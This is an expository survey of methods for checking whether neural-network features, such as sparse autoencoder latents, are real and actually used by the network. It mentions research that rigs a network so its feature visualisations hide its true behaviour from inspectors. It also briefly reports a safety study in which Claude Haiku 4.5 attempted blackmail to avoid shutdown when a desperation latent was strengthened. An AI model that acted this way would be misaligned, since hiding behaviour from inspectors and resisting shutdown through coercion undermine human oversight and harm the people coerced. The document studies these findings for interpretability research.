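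Whether a network's latents concentrated their activity in a small part of the image best predicted how understandable they were. How well the network classified images did not predict this. Six networks are too few to be conclusive, and Zimmermann and colleagues found no reliable relationship of this kind when they compared individual neurons. The clicking task may also favour features with a definite location. A latent for fog could be easy to understand even though there is no particular place to click.

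### Automated scores

Experiments with people are expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 neurons would cost about $25,000, and an autoencoder can have many more latents than that. Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, therefore proposed a monosemanticity score that needs no human judges. It measures how similar the images that activate a neuron or latent are to one another:

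$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n \ne m} a_n a_m s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \ne m} a_n a_m}$$

Here $a_n$ is the activation for image $n$, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and $s_{nm}$ is the similarity of images $n$ and $m$, measured with another network, usually DINOv2. The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight. That formula cannot have produced the published scores, which go up to 1.00, because it would give only 0.0001 to a latent that fired at full strength on 1% of images, all of them identical.

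To check the score against human judgement, Pach and colleagues showed people two sets of images and asked which was more focused on a single thing. The majority agreed with the score in 79.0% of cases. Agreement rose from 55.7% when the two sets' scores were within 0.1 of each other to 93.5% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9. In the CLIP layers tested, the best neurons scored 0.01. The best latents from one type of autoencoder scored between 0.57 and 0.73 when there were as many latents as neurons, and 1.00 when there were 64 times as many.

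These are large differences, but the score measures how similar the images are, not whether people can understand the latent's function. A latent that fired only on two copies of one photograph would score 1. High-low frequency detectors would probably score badly, because a network that compares whole images would give microphones, hummingbirds and MP3 players low similarity scores.

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested descriptions more directly, by adapting a method from research on language models:

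1. Divide each image into 16 squares and have a model write a caption for each square.
2. Give a language model the captions and activations for five images that activate a latent strongly, and have it describe what they have in common.
3. Have the language model use this description to predict the latent's activations in ten other images, five strongly activating and five random.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

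The average correlation ranged from 0.02 to 0.43 across 27 combinations of autoencoder, image network and dataset. In one of these combinations, shuffling the captions reduced the correlation from 0.35 to about zero, so the predictions depended on what the images showed. The scores had a correlation of 0.62 with those of people who did a similar task, but that comparison used only 14 images and two latents, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87. Captions leave out information, so a low score may reflect a poor caption rather than a latent that is hard to understand.

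Chiaburu and colleagues found that their score did not correlate with the monosemanticity score, and that neither correlated strongly with the other standard measures. They concluded that no single measure is enough. This may be right, but part of the disagreement could come from how the monosemanticity score is calculated. For every combination of network and dataset, that score was lower for sparser autoencoders. The formula printed by Pach and colleagues divides by the number of image pairs, which would produce this pattern even if the images for each latent were equally similar.

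### Misleading pictures

The pictures that researchers use to understand a neuron can also mislead them. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, altered InceptionV1 so that its feature visualisations showed something unrelated to its normal behaviour. They started with a neuron $F$ that responds to feathers and a neuron $D$ that responds to doughnuts. They then trained a classifier $E$ that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a generated image, and combined the three into a new neuron:

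$$A = \max(0,\; D - kE) + \max(0,\; F - k(1 - E))$$

The constant $k$ is very large. For a photograph, $E = 1$, so the first term is zero and $A$ equals $F$. For a generated image, $E = 0$ and $A$ equals $D$. The new neuron therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualisation shows a doughnut. The researchers used a similar circuit to make visualisations show the Mona Lisa. When they altered the visualisations of the whole last layer, accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

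This shows that an outside inspector cannot rely on visualisations if the network's owner wants to hide something, but it doesn't show that visualisations of ordinary networks are wrong. To test an ordinary network, Geirhos and colleagues compared how an unaltered InceptionV1 processes photographs of a category, such as cats, with how it processes the visualisation of that category. Through the first two thirds of the network, the cat visualisation produced activations about as different from those of cat photographs as aeroplane photographs did. The activations for the visualisation and the cat photographs became more similar only in the last third. So the visualisation activates the "cat" neuron largely by a different route from photographs of cats. The test covered only neurons in the last layer, so it is weaker evidence against visualisations of early neurons such as curve detectors,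 which researchers have also tested with photographs and drawings.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that knowing where a function is highest and lowest generally isn't enough to predict its other values. For inputs between 0 and 1, the functions $x$ and $x^{20}$ are both lowest at 0 and highest at 1, but at 0.9 the first is 0.9 and the second is about 0.12. Even a perfect visualisation would leave these other values unknown, because it shows only the peak. The researchers recommend using visualisations to suggest explanations and other methods to confirm them.

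### The coffee feature and coffins

Verbal labels can go wrong in the same way. In language models, researchers often have a second model label each latent after reading texts that activate it. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, examined such labels for Llama 3.1 8B. One latent had the label "references to coffee", but it responded to the token "coff", which also begins "coffin". They suppressed the latent and gave the model the start of a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The model wrote words such as "casket" instead of "coffin". The latent therefore has a simple function that people can understand, but its label describes a different one.

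Such a mistake could easily happen if, say, 95 out of 100 occurrences of "coff" in ordinary text are in the word "coffee". A collection of examples will then make "coffee" look like an excellent description, and the difference will show only when someone tests a deliberately chosen word like "coffin". Another latent, with a label about wine and coffee, responded after "cup of" and "drank", even when the next word was "poison", but not to "coffee" on its own. A third had a label about climate change but was active on more than 96% of all tokens. Three latents in different layers had the same label, "references to coffee", but responded to different words and had different effects on the model's output.

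Ronge and colleagues chose these cases as warnings, so they do not show how common bad labels are. Some other labels matched their latents' behaviour well. For example, a different coffee latent responded to coffee-related words in English, German and Japanese, and strengthening it made the model name coffee as its favourite drink.

A label is therefore best treated as a hypothesis about which function a latent computes. It becomes more credible when it correctly predicts activations on new inputs, especially inputs for which rival labels predict something different. If nobody can find a good description, that is only weak evidence that the latent is an artefact, since high-low frequency detectors were also puzzling at first. Even a latent with a good description may not matter to the network. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that the images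 that activate a latent most strongly can form a coherent group even if the latent has no effect on the model's behaviour.

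## Does the network use the feature? Reading, intervention and causal role

A network can compute a function that people fully understand but not use it to produce its output. To test whether the network uses a candidate feature, researchers check whether they can read the feature's value from a layer's activations, then change the activations and measure the effect on the output. Either test can easily give a positive result for a function that the network does not use.

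### Reading a property from a layer

If a layer produces a different activation vector for every input, it loses no information, and an unrestricted decoder can recover any function of the input from the activations. The decoder can identify the input from its vector and look up the function's value. With twenty photographs, it could read an arbitrary feature that picks out photographs 2, 3, 11 and 17. This is true whether or not the network has been trained. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely loses no information about its input in any layer, if we ignore numerical rounding. A decoder's success is therefore evidence about the network only if the decoder is restricted.

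Researchers usually allow only linear decoders, but these can miss a feature that the next layer could easily pick up. Shi and colleagues show this with two binary features, $f_1$ and $f_2$, each present independently with probability $p$. A one-dimensional layer stores them as $h = f_1 - f_2$. A decoder's $R^2$ measures its quality. It is 1 if the decoder always gives the right value and 0 if it does no better than always guessing the average.

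The best linear estimate of $f_1$ is $h/2 + p$. When only the second feature is present, $h = -1$ and the estimate is $p - 0.5$, although the right answer is 0. Writing $v = p(1-p)$ for the variance of each feature, the $R^2$ of this estimate is

$$R^2_{\text{linear}} = \frac{\text{Cov}(f_1, h)^2}{\text{Var}(f_1)\,\text{Var}(h)} = \frac{v^2}{v \cdot 2v} = \frac{1}{2}$$

However rare the features are, no linear decoder can do better. The decoder $\max(0, h)$ makes a mistake only when both features are present, because they then cancel out and it reports neither. This happens with probability $p^2$, so

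$$R^2_{\text{ReLU}} = 1 - \frac{p^2}{p(1-p)} = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p}$$

If each feature is present 5% of the time, the result is 0.95, and at 1% it is 0.99. (The ReLU loses its advantage once $p$ exceeds one third.) A low score from a linear decoder therefore doesn't show that a feature is absent. The result also depends on what the decoder must output. A linear probe that only classifies inputs by whether the first feature is present would do well here, because its threshold can be set at $h = 0.5$.

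The opposite problem is a probe that is too powerful and memorises its training labels. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this called a control task. They gave each word in a vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels from a language model's activations. Since the labels are random, the probe can succeed only by learning which word has which label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real property minus its accuracy on the control task.

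For an image network, a researcher could assign a random 0 or 1 to each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories. Suppose a large probe detects dogs' heads with 95% accuracy and predicts the random labels with 93%, while a small probe scores 90% and 60%. The small probe is less accurate, but its result is better evidence that the layer makes dogs' heads easy to read. Other researchers have proposed weighing a probe's accuracy against its complexity. Sutter, Minder and colleagues consider it an open question how much complexity to allow. Using only linear probes doesn't settle it, since they can read arbitrary XORs that a model has no obvious use for.

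### Six levels of claim

Shi and colleagues arrange claims about features on a scale with six levels:

| Level | What the evidence must show |
|---|---|
| Representation | Some decoder predicts the feature from the layer better than a guess made without the layer |
| Accessibility | A decoder of a stated kind, such as a linear one, reads the feature to a stated accuracy |
| Identification | A method recovers the feature directions themselves, apart from their order, sign and length |
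| Functional substitution | Replacing the activations with a reconstruction preserves the network's behaviour |
| Causal deployment | Changing the feature changes the behaviour through the claimed pathway |
| Mechanistic faithfulness | The account correctly predicts the effects of changes that nobody used to construct it |

A successful probe supports a claim of representation, or of accessibility if the researcher has fixed the kind of decoder and the required accuracy. To show causal deployment, the researcher must intervene on the feature. A resulting change in the output is not enough, because the intervention might have affected the output through some other pathway.

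The levels do not always build on one another. A decoder can read two features accurately even though the data do not determine the directions in which the network stores them. A reconstruction can also preserve every output even though the components that produce it work quite differently from the original network.

Joshi and colleagues use language models' refusals of harmful requests to illustrate the difference between probes and interventions. If a probe on one layer predicts whether the model will refuse, refusal is decodable from that layer. But the layer may not help produce the refusal, because an earlier layer could represent some other concept that affects both this layer and the model's answer. If changing the layer's activations changes how often the model refuses, the layer does affect refusal under the tested conditions. This still does not show that refusal has no other mechanism,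 or that the intervention would work on unfamiliar prompts.

### Features that the network encodes but doesn't use

*The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (Walker, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) includes use in its definition of a feature. The network must extract a common representation for inputs that share some characteristic, such as whiskers, and this representation must influence what the network does later. The paper calls a characteristic "spurious" if the network extracts it but never uses it.

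Separate directions in one layer may not influence the network's output. Suppose that images with and without whiskers produce clearly different activations in layer 5. If every weight from layer 5 to layer 6 is zero, or if the biases in layer 6 are so negative that its ReLUs output zero for all these images, the difference disappears in layer 6, although a probe on layer 5 would still detect it.

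They therefore propose looking for features in what they call centroids instead of activations. As long as the same neurons stay active, a ReLU network responds to small changes as a plain weighted sum. The centroid for an input $x$ describes this local behaviour:

$$\mu(x) = J(x)^\top \mathbf{1}$$

The matrix $J(x)$ contains the slope of each output with respect to each activation, and multiplying by a vector of ones adds up the slopes over all the outputs. Suppose a layer stores colour $c$ and shape $s$, and the rest of the network computes $\max(0, s)$. The output does not depend on colour, so its slope with respect to $c$ is always 0. Its slope with respect to $s$ is 1 if $s$ is positive and 0 if it is negative. A probe on the activations can recover both colour and shape, but a probe on the centroids can recover only whether $s$ is positive.

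To test this, Walker and colleagues used ten colours to colour the images in FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The colour always matched the type of clothing in some versions, was random in others, and matched part of the time in the rest. They trained five networks on each version to classify the clothing. Linear probes could read the colour from the activations even when it was random and therefore useless, but could read it from the centroids only to the extent that it helped to predict the type of clothing.

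The centroids evidently filter out some information that the network does not need. But the experiment varied how useful colour was, and usefulness is only an indirect measure of whether the networks used it. Centroids can also miss features that a network does use. If the rest of the network computes $c + \max(0, s)$, the slope for colour is always 1, so the centroids are the same for every colour even though the output depends on it. A more direct test is to change the feature and see whether the output changes.

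### Defining a feature by its causal role

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as a node in a causal graph, which is a diagram of the variables in a computation and how each affects the others. A node has an input side, which determines its value, and an output side, which determines what its value changes. The carry in hand addition is an example. Its input side is the rule that it equals 1 when the ones digits add up to more than 9, and its output side is that it adds 1 to the tens digit. The functions from inputs to values discussed so far describe only the input side, so they cannot distinguish a carry from a variable that follows the same rule but changes nothing.

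A causal role can also help explain why a node represents one thing and not another. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, adopt three conditions for saying that part of a system represents a property. The part must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for its task, and it must be possible for the part to misrepresent the property. For example, if the carry node is 0 when the ones digits are 7 and 4, it misrepresents the sum, which explains why the tens digit comes out too low.

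### One swap between two inputs

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a complicated system. Roughly, the two must respond in the same way to interventions. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the theory with a task from animal psychology. The input is two pairs of shapes. The answer is "yes" if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither, and "no" otherwise.

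An obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables, one for whether the first pair matches and one for whether the second pair does, and compares them. Now take a small network, simplified from one that Geiger, Harding and Icard describe. It receives 0 for a circle and 1 for a square, and its first layer has two neurons for each pair:

$$\max(0, x_1 - x_2), \quad \max(0, x_2 - x_1), \quad \max(0, x_3 - x_4), \quad \max(0, x_4 - x_3)$$

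The first two neurons add up to $a$, which is 0 if the first pair matches and 1 if it doesn't. The last two add up to $b$, which does the same for the second pair. The rest of the network computes $|a - b|$ and outputs "yes" if the result is 0.

The hypothesis is that the last two neurons play the role of the algorithm's second variable. One swap tests it as follows:

1. Run the network on a base input: square, square, circle, square. Only the first pair matches, so the answer is "no". The first layer's activations are (0, 0, 0, 1).
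2. Run it on a source input: square, circle, circle, circle. Only the second pair matches, so the answer is again "no". The activations are (1, 0, 0, 0).
3. Run the algorithm on the base input, but set its second variable to the value it had for the source input, "match". Both variables are now "match", so the algorithm predicts "yes".
4. Run the network on the base input, but replace the activations of its last two neurons, (0, 1), with those from the source input, (0, 0). Now $a$ and $b$ are both 0, and the network answers "yes".

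The network and the algorithm give the same output after the swap. This is a good test because both inputs on their own give "no", so the swap did not simply carry over the source's answer. Researchers repeat the test for many pairs of inputs and report the share of swaps on which the outputs match, called the interchange intervention accuracy. With two shapes there are 16 inputs, so each variable allows 256 swaps. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues use three shapes, which gives 81 inputs and 6,561 swaps for each variable. The network they built by hand to implement the algorithm matches it on every swap.

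In a trained network, a variable rarely has its own separate set of neurons. When Geiger and others trained a network on this task, they found no set of neurons that played the role of either variable. They then used distributed alignment search, which learns a rotation of the layer's activation space. The method rotates the activations for both inputs, swaps some of the rotated coordinates, and rotates the result back. Training adjusts the rotation so that the network's answers after a swap match the algorithm's as often as possible. With the learned rotation, they found both variables.

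### Matching any network to any algorithm

The success of this method depends on how freely the researcher may redescribe the activations. A rotation is a fairly restricted map. Other maps can bend and stretch the space in complicated ways, and features may well need some of this freedom, since networks may not store everything linearly. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that with unrestricted maps, any network matches any algorithm for the task it performs. The main conditions are that the network solves the task, no layer loses information about the input, every layer can lead to every possible output, and the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables.

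The reason is similar to why an unrestricted decoder can read any function. After a swap, the new coordinates combine one variable from the source input with everything else from the base input. Usually no real input produces this combination, so the map can translate it into any activation vector, including one for which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts.

They also trained flexible maps in practice. On the task with two pairs, a rotation matched the algorithm much less well in the third layer of a small network than in earlier layers, which seemed to show that the variables were in the earlier layers. A flexible map matched the algorithm almost perfectly in every layer, and the match was still over 80% in a network with random weights.

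They then tested Pythia, a family of language models, on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the two names come in the same order both times or in reverse order the second time. Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task, but a flexible map reached 100% accuracy on swaps in untrained models of all four sizes. In the largest model, which started to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, the most flexible map was nearly perfect throughout training. The accuracy of a linear map followed the model's own performance more closely.

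The map had learned the task, while the untrained models supplied information about the input and a way to produce outputs. The result therefore does not show that the models had a feature for the order of the names. Sutter, Minder and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who use only linear maps may miss features stored in other ways, but with unrestricted maps they can find any feature they look for. The team knows of no principled way to decide how much to restrict the maps.

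One result suggests that testing a map on new inputs can help show whether it has found how the model represents a feature. A map trained on sentences with one set of names had low accuracy on sentences with another set. If it had found how the model represents word order, it should have worked for the new names too.

Geiger, Harding and Icard build their reply on this idea. They compare the theorem to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who objected that under loose definitions of computation, almost any physical object can implement any program. They accept the conclusion for a minimal sense of "implement", because even a contrived map gives a researcher precise control over the network, but they argue that not every such implementation explains anything. Suppose a child solves the task with shapes and faces, and we credit the child with the algorithm that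 compares two relations. We would then expect the child to solve it with arrows too, and would withdraw the explanation if the child failed.

They cite experiments by Jing Huang and others on language models that had to judge whether a price lay between two numbers. Variables found with linear maps helped predict whether a model would still answer correctly when the task changed in an irrelevant way, such as from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira. Sutter, Minder and colleagues also think generalisation should have a crucial role, so the disagreement is mostly about what "implement" means. Both sides agree that successful swaps on a narrow set of inputs are not enough to explain how a network works.

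### Parasite features

Restricting the maps to linear ones does not remove the problem entirely. *Parasite Features* starts with a thought experiment about a language model that handles English verbs correctly. Someone adds one neuron that records whether the subject of the sentence is male or female. The neuron has no outgoing weights, so the model behaves exactly as before.

Let $g$ be the neuron's activation, which is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman". Let $v$ be the activation along a direction that controls the verb. The model prefers "is" if $v$ is negative and "are" if it is positive. For "The man next to the counter", $(g, v) = (-1, -1)$, and for "The woman next to the counter", $(g, v) = (1, -1)$. The model correctly prefers "is" in both cases.

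Now suppose a researcher tests the absurd hypothesis that male subjects take "is" and female subjects take "are". A linear map can describe the same activations with two new coordinates:

$$y_1 = g, \qquad y_2 = v - g$$

Swapping $y_1$ between sentences while keeping $y_2$ fixed has these effects:

| Base sentence | Source of $y_1$ | New $v$ | Preferred verb | Hypothesis predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
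| Man | Woman | 1 | are | are |
| Woman | Man | −3 | is | is |
| Man | Man | −1 | is | is |
| Woman | Woman | −1 | is | are |

Whenever the swap changes the gender, the verb changes as the hypothesis predicts. The map causes this change, because keeping $v - g$ fixed while raising $g$ by 2 also raises $v$ by 2. The neuron cannot have caused it, because nothing reads the neuron. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call such a result a parasite feature. It joins a direction that distinguishes the inputs to a separate direction that steers the output, although the model does not connect the two.

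They prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever a layer has two such directions and the first separates the inputs cleanly enough. Rotations can also produce parasites, but under stricter conditions. In the example, a rotation that mixes the two directions equally would move $v$ only from −1 to 0, which is not quite enough to change the verb. If the inert neuron's values were −3 and 3, the same rotation would move $v$ to 2, which is enough to change it.

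The same effect can occur in a real model without an artificial neuron. The researchers tested the hypothesis about men and women on Pythia-1B, using a map slightly more flexible than a rotation: a rotation followed by an arbitrary linear map on two of the rotated coordinates. This gave strong control over the verb, while rotations alone had a weaker and less consistent effect. The researchers then moved the activations to many points in the two-dimensional plane the map had found. The sentences were separated by gender along one diagonal, while the preferred verb changed along the other. For a real feature, whether the subject is singular or plural, the sentences already lay in the regions for their own verbs.

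Another test used whether a sentence was about food or entertainment to control whether Llama 3.1 8B described it as positive or negative. Swapping between the two topics made the target word, on average, 37 times more probable relative to the other word. This worked even with nouns and adjectives that were not in the map's training data, so generalising to new words does not rule out a parasite.

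Their second main experiment concerned a feature that researchers had seriously proposed. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and a benchmark for interpretability methods suggests that it might use a carry. The carry is 1 for 27 + 64 and 0 for 18 + 11. If the model has this feature, replacing the first sum's carry with the second's should change the first answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a feature, but the slightly freer map succeeded.

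Two further tests suggest that it had found a parasite. In the first, the researchers trained maps to use the same carry information to change the answer by other amounts, from 1 to 9. Each map succeeded at least 96.6% of the time. A real carry changes a sum by 10, and there is no reason for a model to have a feature that changes it by 7 whenever the ones digits add up to more than 9. The success with 10 is therefore weak evidence for a carry feature.

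In the second, they removed the two dimensions that the map had found and let the model continue. Its accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions instead left it at 99.12% on average, with a spread of 0.13 points over ten trials. The slightly larger drop suggests that these two dimensions may contribute a little, but the model does not depend on them. The researchers note that models sometimes make up for a missing component, so this test alone is not conclusive. The results also don't rule out a carry, which the model might represent non-linearly.

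### Telling parasites from real features

These experiments suggest some safeguards. Researchers can plot how inputs and outputs vary in the space the map has found, try the same method on a variable the model could not plausibly use, and remove the supposed feature to see whether performance suffers. Sutter, Yao and colleagues ask for more checks when a simple map fails and a more flexible one succeeds, but they do not want researchers to give up flexible maps, since some features may require them.

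Comparing the algorithm with the model's ordinary behaviour also helps in some cases. The last row of the table shows that the absurd hypothesis is wrong, because the model still prefers "is" for a woman when gender is unchanged. The same check would expose the link between food and negative reviews, but not a false carry, because an algorithm with a carry gives the same sums as the model.

In 2024, Aleksandar Makelov and others described interventions that combine two directions, one that doesn't affect the rest of the model and one that can steer the output but is normally inactive. They called the results illusions. Zhengxuan Wu and others replied that using a direction with no effect is not a mistake in itself. A feature's direction may differ from the one that later layers read, so changing a real feature may also change something those layers don't use.

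*Parasite Features* accepts this point but attributes the fault to joining two directions that are causally unrelated in the model. It defines "causally unrelated" only informally, counting two directions as unrelated if their properties have nothing to do with each other in the training data, or if moving along one direction does not affect how the model responds to the other. The first condition clearly holds for gender and English verbs. It does not help with the carry, because carrying is part of addition, so that case depends on the further tests.

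### Predicting use from downstream connections

Testing thousands of latents by intervention is slow, so it would help to know in advance which ones matter. In preliminary notes from May 2026, Anthropic examined latents from a relative of the sparse autoencoder. The question "What is the color of grass?" activated two latents for green in similar middle layers. The two were most active on similar texts, and both directly promoted output words related to green. But suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

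The first latent connected to later latents for naming colours, including one that makes the model produce the word "green", while the second connected to latents for the colour codes used on web pages. The researchers measured these connections by the weights between latents, adjusted for how often the latents are active together. The evidence that InceptionV1 uses its curve detectors is similar, and came partly from later neurons that build circles and spirals out of them.

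To see whether connections help in general, they collected ten groups of three to five similar latents. In each group, suppressing only one latent changed the answer to a given prompt. They asked the language model Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the latents from most to least likely to be that one. A score of 0 means that it always ranked the right latent first, and random ranking would average 0.5:

| Information about each latent | Average score |
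|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| The same texts and the output words it favours | 0.446 |
| The same texts and its downstream connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The usual descriptions, based on the texts that activate a latent, were hardly better than chance. Connections improved the ranking, but there were only ten groups and the best score is still far from 0. Connections can therefore suggest which latents to test but cannot replace the test.

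In an example from Anthropic's safety research, Claude Haiku 4.5 could avoid being shut down by blackmailing someone, which it normally refuses to do. Of several latents related to desperation, one had connections that suggested a role in acting on desperation, while the others seemed to concern talking about it. Strengthening that one led the model to attempt blackmail, but strengthening the others did not.

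The connections also showed when the apparently idle latent for green would matter. When the researchers asked the model for the hexadecimal code for green, suppressing this latent changed the answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue). An intervention that has no effect therefore shows only that the network did not rely on the feature for the inputs tested.

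## Does the feature survive a change of network or method?

Suppressing a latent and watching the output change gives evidence about only one network, from one analysis. The latent might still depend on an accident in the training of that network or of the autoencoder, so researchers repeat the analysis with something changed. A real curve feature, for example, should appear in other networks and in a second run of the same method. The method should also score worse on tests when researchers fix parts of it at random values or apply it to a network that has learned nothing.

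### Neurons in a large enough network

The third working definition of Elhage and colleagues makes recurrence part of what a feature is. A property of the input is a feature if a sufficiently large network will reliably dedicate a neuron to it. One way to write this is that $f$ is a feature if there is a size $N$ such that, for every $n > N$,

$$P(\text{a trained network with } n \text{ neurons has a neuron dedicated to } f) \ge 1 - \delta$$

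where $\delta$ is a small allowance for failures. The size $N$ can differ from feature to feature. Elhage and colleagues expect even very large networks to keep many of their features in superposition, but they also expect any given feature to get its own neuron eventually, provided that some features matter more than others. The two expectations are compatible. Suppose a network with $n$ neurons gives one each to the $n/2$ most important features and squeezes the next $3n$ into the remaining neurons. Most features are then in superposition at every size, but the thousandth most important one has its own neuron in any network with at least 2,000.

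This definition covers features that nobody understands yet. If larger networks have separate neurons for cats and cars, it also sensibly counts "cat" and "car" as features, but not the mixture of the two.

Elhage and colleagues call the definition "slightly circular" but do not explain why. The likely reason is that to tell whether a network "dedicates" a neuron to a feature, one must already know which functions are single features. For example, InceptionV1 has a neuron for cat faces, car fronts and cat legs. That neuron is dedicated to one property, rather than shared among several, only if the combination counts as a single property.

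The definition also assumes that inputs have a definite list of properties and that a large network would give each property its own unit. The first assumption is doubtful because properties can overlap, as "dog" and "greyhound" do. The second can fail because a network may have an ability that no unit represents, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett called tacit representation. For example, a chess network might always move its knights legally because many parts of it work together, although no neuron represents the rule.

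The definition is also hard to use in practice when researchers have seen a feature only in superposition, because applying it means predicting what larger networks would do, and those networks may not exist. Elhage and colleagues accept that the definition is unhelpful in these cases, which they consider much more common than cases like the curve detector.

### The same neurons in different networks

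Olah and colleagues found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in four image networks with different designs: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. They also saw a couple of these low-level features in networks trained on Places365, a dataset of place photographs, instead of ImageNet. They called this evidence "anecdotal" because they had not compared the networks systematically. They also warned that two neurons can be highly correlated and still detect different things. For example, a fur detector and a dog-body detector would fire on many of the same photographs.

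Amil Dravid and others made a systematic search in *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), which takes its name from the stone that carries one text in three scripts. Their method had five steps:

1. Have an image generator produce 1,600 images, and record the activations of its neurons at every position.
2. Show the same images to a second network, such as a classifier, and record its activations.
3. Calculate the correlation between every neuron in the generator and every neuron in the second network, over all images and positions.
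4. Keep a pair only if each neuron is among the other's five best matches.
5. Repeat this with more networks, and keep the generator's neurons that have a partner in all of them.

The search covered three generators and five other networks, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. Some had learned from labels, some from captions and some from images alone. The search typically found about 50 shared concepts, including heads, hands, contours, shading and skin tone. That is few for networks with thousands of neurons, because a neuron counted only if it had a match in every network.

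Comparing positions as well as images makes an accidental match less likely, although fur and dogs' bodies still occupy much the same positions. The researchers could also use the generator to produce new images that activated a matched pair. For one pair that might have represented hats, these images showed that the shared concept was the colour red.

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, asked how the number of shared neurons changes as networks grow. They matched generators with other image networks of similar size, from about 40,000 to 600,000 neurons, and kept only pairs in which each neuron was the other's single best match. The number of matches $R$ followed a power law in the number of neurons $n$:

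$$R = c\,n^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha \approx 0.5 \text{ to } 0.7$$

With $\alpha = 0.6$, a network with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many shared ones, so their share of all neurons falls to about 40% of what it was. Language models followed the same pattern. Untrained networks had few matches, and the number did not grow steadily with size, so the matching procedure alone does not explain the result. The shared neurons also became more selective in larger networks, while the other neurons did not.

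Dravid and colleagues attribute the pattern to competition between features for neurons. A neuron dominated by one important feature is much the same in every network, but a neuron that combines many unimportant features combines different ones in each network. As networks grow, more features have their own neuron, but the number of features in superposition grows faster.

This is roughly what we would expect from the definition by large networks. It is only a partial test, because the definition requires a particular feature to keep its neuron in every larger network, while the power law only describes the number of matches at each size. Two neurons can also be each other's best match without matching closely.

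Matching single neurons misses any feature that two networks share but store along different directions. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) addresses this by training one set of latents for several networks at once. The activations of one network are encoded into the shared latents, and a separate decoder for each network reconstructs that network's activations. A latent that helps reconstruct every network's activations is a candidate for a shared feature. Because training favors such latents, it is useful to compare the reconstructions with those of an ordinary autoencoder trained on each network alone. If the shared latents give much less accurate reconstructions, the networks have less in common than those latents suggest.

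Olah and colleagues also speculated that features might recur in brains. They noted that neuroscientists believe some animals have curve detectors, and that some neuroscientists had suggested looking for high-low frequency detectors, which researchers first noticed in artificial networks. Finding high-low frequency detectors in an animal would be stronger evidence than finding them in another image network, since animals don't learn from ImageNet. The common cause would more plausibly be the visual world, where sharp objects stand in front of blurred backgrounds.

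### A different random start

A sparse autoencoder begins training with random weights. If it finds the features a network really has, the starting weights should make little difference. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this on the language model Pythia 160M in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two autoencoders with 32,768 latents each on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights.

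The latents of an autoencoder have no fixed order, so the researchers used an algorithm that pairs each latent in one autoencoder with a different latent in the other to maximize the average similarity, once using the encoder's weights and once using the decoder's. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both sets of weights. Only 42% of the latents were shared, and 30% were shared between two autoencoders with 131,000 latents trained on the larger model Llama 3 8B.

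Leask and colleagues found close matches for 94% of latents in GPT-2, using smaller autoencoders of an older type that penalises total activity. Paulo and Belrose confirmed that this type is more stable than the newer TopK type, which keeps a fixed number of the most active latents for each input. In their tests, agreement also fell as autoencoders got larger and rose with longer training.

Shared latents had better verbal descriptions on average, but some latents without a partner also had good ones. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted where it fired with a score of 0.865 out of 1. The latent assigned to it in the other autoencoder had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and responded to something else.

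An unshared latent could therefore be an artefact, or it could be a real feature that the other autoencoder had no room for. Further runs with new random starts help only a little to tell these apart. With nine autoencoders, about 35% of latents still appeared in only one. If every latent had the same 42% chance of turning up in another run, only $0.58^8$, or about 1%, would be missing from all eight others. A mixture fits much better: about 38% of latents recur every time, and each of the remaining 62% has a 7% chance of recurring in any other run:

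$$0.38 + 0.62 \times 0.07 \approx 0.42, \qquad 0.62 \times 0.93^8 \approx 0.35$$

The second group has about 20,000 latents in each autoencoder. If these are real features drawn at random from a larger pool, the pool has about 290,000 features (20,000/0.07), which is not absurd for a language model. But the same figures would arise if the autoencoder had about 290,000 equally good ways to rebuild the leftover activity, none of them special to the network.

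Paulo and Belrose also suggest that some disagreement could come from autoencoders dividing the same multidimensional feature in different ways. A simple circle would not produce this disagreement. If two autoencoders each divide a circle into eight evenly spaced latents, each decoder direction in one is within 22.5° of a direction in the other, which gives a cosine of at least 0.92. The directions can differ more when a feature fills more dimensions.

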